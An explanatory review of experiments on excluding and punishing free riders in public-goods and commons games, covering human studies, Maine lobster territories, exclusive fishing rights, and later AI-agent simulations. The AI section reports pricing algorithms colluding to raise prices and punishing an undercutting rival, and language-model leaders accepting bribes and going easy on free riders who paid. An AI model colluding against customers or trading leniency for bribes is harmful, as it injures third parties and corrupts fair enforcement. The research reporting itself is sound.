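In *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, Liddell and Kruschke had participants play with automated players whose actual contributions sometimes differed by accident from their intended ones. When deciding whether to fine someone, participants gave more weight to the actual contribution than to the intended one. A group that expelled people on this basis would lose members who had meant to contribute.

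Temporary exclusion reduces the damage from a mistake and gives free riders a chance to reform. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, readmitted players moved closer to the average contribution but still gave less than the others, and groups were more likely to expel them again. Solda and Villeval found that cooperation after readmission depended on how long the exclusion lasted and what people thought the others had intended by it.

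### Paying to get in

A group can avoid expulsion votes by requiring a minimum contribution from anyone who wants to use the good. If the minimum in the four-player game is 20 tokens, a player who refuses keeps 20. A player who pays gets back 32 if all three others pay, 24 if two do, 16 if one does and 8 if none do. A selfish player therefore gains by paying if at least two others pay, so everyone paying and nobody paying are both equilibria.

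Swope (2002), in *An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods*, found that requiring a minimum contribution for access to the good raised total contributions in most cases but did not always make people better off. Excluding someone from a good that others can still enjoy in full wastes a benefit that would have cost nothing to provide. When players failed to coordinate, contributions and welfare could both fall. The results also depended on how high the minimum was and how much the public good paid.

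Exclusion wastes less when a good becomes crowded, because each newcomer reduces what the others get. In *Coming and going*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009) compared three sets of rules for joining and leaving groups that shared such a good. When entry was restricted, members contributed more at a given group size, and groups suffered less from crowding and came closer to the best size.

### Keeping poachers out

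Members of a commons have little reason to hold back if outsiders can take whatever they leave. De Geest, Stranlund and Spraggon (2017), in *Deterring poaching of a common pool resource*, studied this problem with five "insiders" and three "outsiders" who shared a resource. Each could harvest up to 12 units a round. De Geest (2017), in *Three Essays on Defending Common-Pool Resources*, gives the predicted outcomes when everyone else acts selfishly:

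| What the insiders achieve | Each insider harvests | Each outsider harvests | Each insider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restraint nor exclusion | 8.05 | 8.05 | 138.9 |
| Restraint among themselves | 3.65 | 12 | 139.5 |
| Exclusion of outsiders | 12 | 0 | 172.8 |
| Both | 7.25 | 0 | 217.9 |

Restraint alone gains the insiders almost nothing, because the outsiders take more. Once the outsiders are gone, restraint raises each insider's earnings by another 45. In this game, boundaries therefore matter mainly because they make it worthwhile for members to follow their own rules.

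The experiment involved 96 students in Massachusetts, with four groups in each of three versions. Insiders could talk in every other round and fine one another at a ratio of 3. They could also fine any outsider they observed, but they could not physically keep anyone out.

| Outsiders the insiders could observe | Insiders' average harvest | Outsiders' average harvest | Share of an observed outsider's gain removed by fines |
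|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 6.8 | – |
| One of three, chosen at random | 6.1 | 8.0 | 40% |
| All three | 5.8 | 6.0 | 13% |

Fines were far too low to stop poaching. To deter a selfish outsider, a fine would have had to equal the whole gain from poaching when insiders could observe everyone, and three times that gain when insiders could observe only one in three. Insiders mostly ignored small amounts of poaching.

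Surprisingly, outsiders poached most under partial monitoring. De Geest suggests that weak, random fines weakened the restraint outsiders showed when nobody could fine them. The expected fine removed roughly 13 percent of the gain from poaching under both partial and full monitoring, so its average size does not explain why poaching was lower under full monitoring. However, insiders increased their fines much more steeply for heavy poaching under full monitoring. With only four groups in each version, chance may also explain part of the pattern.

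Stronger enforcement helps but may not stop all poaching. *Co-enforcement of Common Pool Resources to Deter Encroachment* (Chávez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2021) reports a field experiment in Chile in which insiders invested more in monitoring when penalties were higher or when they could vote on how much to invest. Either change eliminated the average gain from poaching, but some outsiders continued to poach.

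Confronting a real poacher can be dangerous. *Hunting for a solution* reports that nearly half of surveyed fishers had seen poaching and that the most common response was to do nothing, often to avoid conflict.

### Lobster territories in Maine

Lobster fishers in Maine have long kept outsiders away without any legal right to do so. The anthropologist James Acheson described their methods in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). As Perry explains in a legal commentary, Acheson spent fifteen years studying communities along the central coast, and the system he described became a leading example of lasting, informal property rights.

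Fishers from each harbour claimed the nearby waters and defended them, sometimes with secret violence. Boundaries moved when one harbour's "gang" gained strength at another's expense. Acheson described two types of territory. Fishers defended the whole perimeter of some, but in "nucleated" territories they maintained exclusive rights less fully. The type of territory affected how intensively people fished, which strongly affected both the lobsters and the local economy. This suggests that exclusion mattered, although communities that guarded their waters more closely may also have differed in other ways.

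The lobster industry also restrains its own members. According to the University of Maine, the industry lobbied for size limits, local closed seasons and a ban on taking egg-bearing females. Fishers also support a programme that protects breeding lobsters by marking them with a V-shaped notch. Catches were at record levels when Acheson later wrote about these rules.

Meanwhile, the territories were changing. *Capturing the Commons* describes how larger boats let people set more traps offshore, in waters that several harbours already shared or that nobody had fished. In a study of the Mount Desert Island region, Cardoso (2020) found that Bar Harbor fishers had lost much of their inshore territory as the number of licence holders rose sharply. Local territories therefore cannot be the only reason for the high catches, and the evidence does not separate their effect from that of the conservation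 rules.

### Exclusive fishing rights

Some governments give communities a legal right to keep others out. Webster and colleagues studied one island's reef and lagoon in Tonga after a new arrangement closed them to fishers from other areas. According to Conservation Evidence's *Establish territorial fishing use rights*, total catch rates did not rise over the next five years, and they fell for three of the six species groups. Total fishing effort did not fall, so the people who still had access may have fished more. The study covers only one island, but it shows that excluding outsiders does not always reduce the use of a resource.

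Chile created many exclusive fishing territories after unrestricted fishing in the early 1990s nearly wiped out some of its shellfish. De Geest credits the system with the shellfish's recovery. By 2015, fishers caught more limpets, kelp and sea urchins for the same effort inside these territories than outside, but catch rates in the surrounding open areas seemed to be falling.

Some of the gap may therefore reflect damage outside the territories. Suppose two equal areas each have a catch rate of 10, and closing one to outsiders moves boats to the other. If the rates become 12 and 8, the closed area's rate is 50 percent higher, although the average is still 10. Tree felling in Uganda shifted in a similar way when villagers monitored only part of the forest.

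### Who belongs inside?

A boundary that protects a resource can still be unfair to the people it leaves out. People may also favour their own group even when everyone would gain more from cooperating across groups. Chakravarty and Fonseca (2016), in *Discrimination via Exclusion*, let members of different social groups contribute either to a good for everyone or to one that only their own group could use. Adding the exclusive good raised total contributions, but a significant share went to it even when the good for everyone gave higher returns.

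Boundaries can also divide a community that depends on the resource. *Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries* (2024) notes that restricting access through tradable individual rights has created wealth and promoted conservation, but also reduced employment and increased inequality in fishing communities. Giving the rights to whole communities might avoid some of this harm, but few independent studies have evaluated such programmes.

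## Do AI agents punish free riders, and does it help them cooperate?

Researchers have also put AI agents into these games. In older experiments, the agents learned by trial and error, repeating whatever earned them more. In 2017, Perolat and co-authors reported that agents harvesting a shared resource learned to shut others out of it. Researchers later trained agents on public sanctions.

Agents can also learn to punish in ways that harm outsiders. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to cooperate by keeping prices above the competitive level, so customers paid more. When one seller undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war.

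Most recent experiments use large language models, usually with no special training for the game. A program describes the game in words, the model replies with a decision, and the program reports the outcome before the next round.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated with AI agents the human experiment in which players chose between a group with sanctions and one without, using the same payoffs. Seven agents, all running the same model, played for 15 rounds. Members of the group with sanctions could punish or reward one another. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round. It earned 52 if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

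The table gives averages over all rounds. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
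| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, most of them by a wide margin. People in the original experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

Even rare punishment was expensive. A token spent on punishment costs the group 4 tokens, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The Llama agents contributed 18.7 tokens and earned 46.8 each, but they would have earned about 51 if nobody had punished. The GPT-4o agents contributed 5 fewer tokens, hardly ever punished and earned the most.

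It is unclear whether the sanctions caused any of this cooperation. The agents always had both groups to choose from, so there is no comparison with agents that had no access to sanctions. Models that contributed a lot might have done so without sanctions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models cooperated less than the others. The difference between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini remained when they varied the rules and the wording of the prompt. But the results don't show that more reasoning makes a model free ride, because reasoning models also differ from the others in the rest of their training. Within o3-mini, contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as the reasoning effort increased, although the highest setting had only one run.

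The experiment ran between January and March 2025, and all of the models it tested are now old, so its results are a poor guide to what current models would do.

### Does a punishment stage raise contributions?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests the effect of punishment more directly, by running the same game with and without it. The players were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Size here means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The rules followed Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiment in 16 cities.

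| Parameters | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

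Punishment did not raise contributions at any size. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens.

Poor targeting may partly explain why punishment failed to raise contributions, since three of the models punished high contributors most. Revenge does not seem to be why they did this, because agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. But targeting cannot fully explain the failure, because the largest model punished low contributors more, as people usually do, and its contributions still did not rise.

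Teo suggests that these models reason to a fixed depth. In the underlying theory, a level-0 player chooses without thinking strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. On Teo's account, a model acquires a level for each type of game during training and keeps it whatever happens during play. Without punishment, the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose, while people's fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but announcing the last round made no consistent difference.

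Punishment may have failed because the agents did not learn from earlier rounds and so had no reason to change their behaviour after being punished. The program also recorded zero punishment when it could not read an agent's reply, so some agents may have tried to punish without success.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar pattern in a wider range of small open models. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option to punish significantly reduced last-round contributions, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

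The typical model spent 2.5 tokens per agent per round on punishment. When each token spent removes three from the punished agent, this costs the group 10 tokens per agent, while moving from no contributions to full contributions gains only 12. Heavy punishment may have discouraged contributing, but falling contributions may also have provoked more punishment. Several models also had little room to improve, since five of the eleven with complete results contributed at least 89 percent of their tokens in the last round of games without punishment.

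*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a more positive result. In its simulation, agents used punishment in every run, and last-round contributions were always higher with it than without it. After some initial punishment, contributions stayed higher even though no agent punished again. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found much the same pattern in their 50-round experiment with people.

The effect of punishment can also differ between models under the same rules. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided how much to give one another. The more successful half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. When punishment was available, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it sparingly and scored somewhat higher. Agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

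In another experiment, by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents learned to punish others for not punishing cheats. But when the prompt made agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents who punished cheating were punished for it.

### Bribing the agent that sets the fines

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested punishment by a single leader, using GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are newer than the models in the other experiments. Five agents received 10 points each per round for 15 rounds. One of them was the leader throughout and could fine the others without spending its own points. In some versions, agents could also send one another points with a private note, so members could offer the leader a bribe. Accepting a bribe did not stop the leader from fining the member who had paid it.

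Luna leaders treated free riders who offered payment much more gently. The table gives average fines when past payments were private.

| What the leader was told to maximise | Fine for a free rider who offered nothing | Fine for a free rider who offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Its own earnings and the group's | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the group's taking priority | 2.3 | 0.7 |

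The marginal per capita return was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, so a member gained 7, 5 or 3 points by keeping all 10. An average fine of 7.7 would remove any of these gains. A free rider who pays a 1-point bribe and a fine of 1.8 loses only 2.8 points, less than the smallest gain. Leaders who put the group first set fines that were, on average, too low to deter free riding, even when nobody offered a bribe.

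In Luna groups, allowing private payments reduced earnings by 5.5 to 8.4 percent. When all members could see past contributions, offers and fines, the loss was 8.4 to 20.2 percent. Members may have learned from the public record that bribery worked, but the experiment does not establish this.

Claude Haiku 5.5 members, by contrast, rarely offered bribes, and their leaders did not reward bribes with lower fines. But when payments were possible, leaders told to maximise only their own earnings imposed higher fines, and contributions fell. Group earnings dropped by 11.5 percent when payments were private. Punishment could lose a group more than it gained, as it does in many human groups.

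Baltaji and Varshney's results show how bribery and excessive fines can weaken a central sanction among recent models. They did not run groups without fines, so their results don't show whether those models cooperate better with a central sanction than without one.

### Agents that share a commons

The same gap affects one of the main commons simulations. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents harvest from a renewable resource, punish one another at their own cost and vote on a shared norm. The norm was a short written statement, and each agent judged for itself whether another had broken it. The setup draws on several of Ostrom's design principles.

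In a preliminary simulation by Gupta and colleagues, simple rule-following agents depleted the resource faster once punishment was switched off. In the experiment with language models, agents could always punish, but some versions removed the vote and the information that let agents learn from more successful peers. With both removed, groups lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions. This suggests that shared norms and learning help language models manage a commons, but the experiment did not measure the effect of punishment.

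In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents who shared a fishery write their own rules. The game lasted up to 12 rounds, and each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to avoid starving. Agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limited catches, imposed penalties, moved savings between agents or expelled an agent. A checker tested each law and showed its immediate effects before a majority vote decided whether it took effect.

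Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each model five times in each condition. A run counted as a success if the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelling a member did not count as a failure.

| Fish supply, compared with the 35 units needed per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant: 50 units a round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
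| Tight: falls to 32.5, with an early surplus that just covers the gap | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal: falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When fish were abundant, self-government raised the number of successful runs from 21 out of 40 to 30 out of 40, an increase of 22.5 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Under fatal scarcity, self-government made almost no difference.

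A supply of 28 units feeds exactly four agents, so expelling one member early enough could have saved the rest. Across the three conditions, 17 percent of proposals were laws to expel a named member immediately, but only 1.6 percent of those passed. In a separate test, voters approved an expulsion law 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody.

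Agents here voted to expel others because the group had too many members to feed, whereas in some earlier experiments people voted out low contributors. An expelled agent therefore need not have done anything wrong. When Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, their support for expelling another agent fell by 28 points.

Under fatal scarcity, the success rate rose to 27.5 percent when the agents reasoned at greater length, and to the same level when they instead started with a shared reserve of 100 units. The first result is further evidence that reasoning does not always undermine cooperation. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning expelled members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five members.

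These results measure the effect of self-government as a whole. Catch limits and help for poor members made up about three-quarters of the proposals, so penalties for overfishing may have contributed little to the gain under abundance.

### Do the models recognise the game?

Language models have probably read about public-goods games during training, so they may repeat what they have read instead of responding to the situation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompt told the model that it was playing a public goods game. Leaving out the name may not prevent this. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes a reply in which a model given only the rules of a two-player version called it a classic scenario and named it correctly.

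Recognizing the game could push a model toward either free riding or cooperation. In textbook theory, selfish players neither contribute nor punish, but in the famous experiments people did punish, and contributions then rose. The free riding by o1-mini fits the theory and the result in *Bias Cascade* fits the experiments, so either could come from memory. Teo and Bin Tareaf found that contributions fell, which fits neither, so simple recall is a less likely explanation for their results.

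Researchers can test whether a model is recalling a familiar answer by changing the payoffs so that the answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this in the ultimatum game by giving responders 40 points whenever they rejected an offer, so a responder who wants more points should reject every offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models used that cutoff. Another, Qwen3-32B, began rejecting offers of 30 or less, close to where people often do, but still accepted 33 and 37.

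This is good evidence that some models rely on remembered human behaviour in bargaining. It does not show that they do so when they punish free riders. However, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which contributions to a public good stayed the same even when the good returned nothing. A comparable test would make punishment ineffective and check whether agents stopped paying for it.

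Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs, so the agents had to work this out from what happened to them and others. That makes a memorised answer harder to apply, although a model might still recognise an overused fishery.

### Who decides what the agents want?

People in these experiments play for money they can keep, but a language model's tokens are only numbers in a prompt, so the researcher usually has to tell the model why they matter. Baltaji and Varshney, for example, told every agent to maximise its own final payoff. Anagnou and Salge argue that behaviour in such experiments depends largely on the goals and payoffs the researcher sets, and reveals little about what the models would treat as important without them.

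A few words in a prompt can greatly change how agents behave. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models to write strategies for a public-goods game without punishment. Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time when the model was prompted to care about the group, and 8 percent when it was prompted to be selfish. In Rehm's fishery, when scarcity was fatal, agents voted for their own expulsion 91 percent of the time after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 percent after a note about self-interest.

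Instructions may matter less when the highest-earning behavior spreads by imitation. Willis and colleagues simulated users who tended to imitate others whose agents had earned more. In groups of four, 40 percent of users ended up with agents instructed to help the group, and the population achieved 65 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. In groups of 64, those figures were 11 percent and 4 percent. Punishment is supposed to prevent this kind of decline, but the simulation did not test whether it does.

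Agents outside the laboratory rarely receive a score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" while trying to be helpful to the supplier's agent. They propose replaying records from such systems without the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another. If cooperation then broke down, that would be evidence that those rewards and punishments had sustained it.
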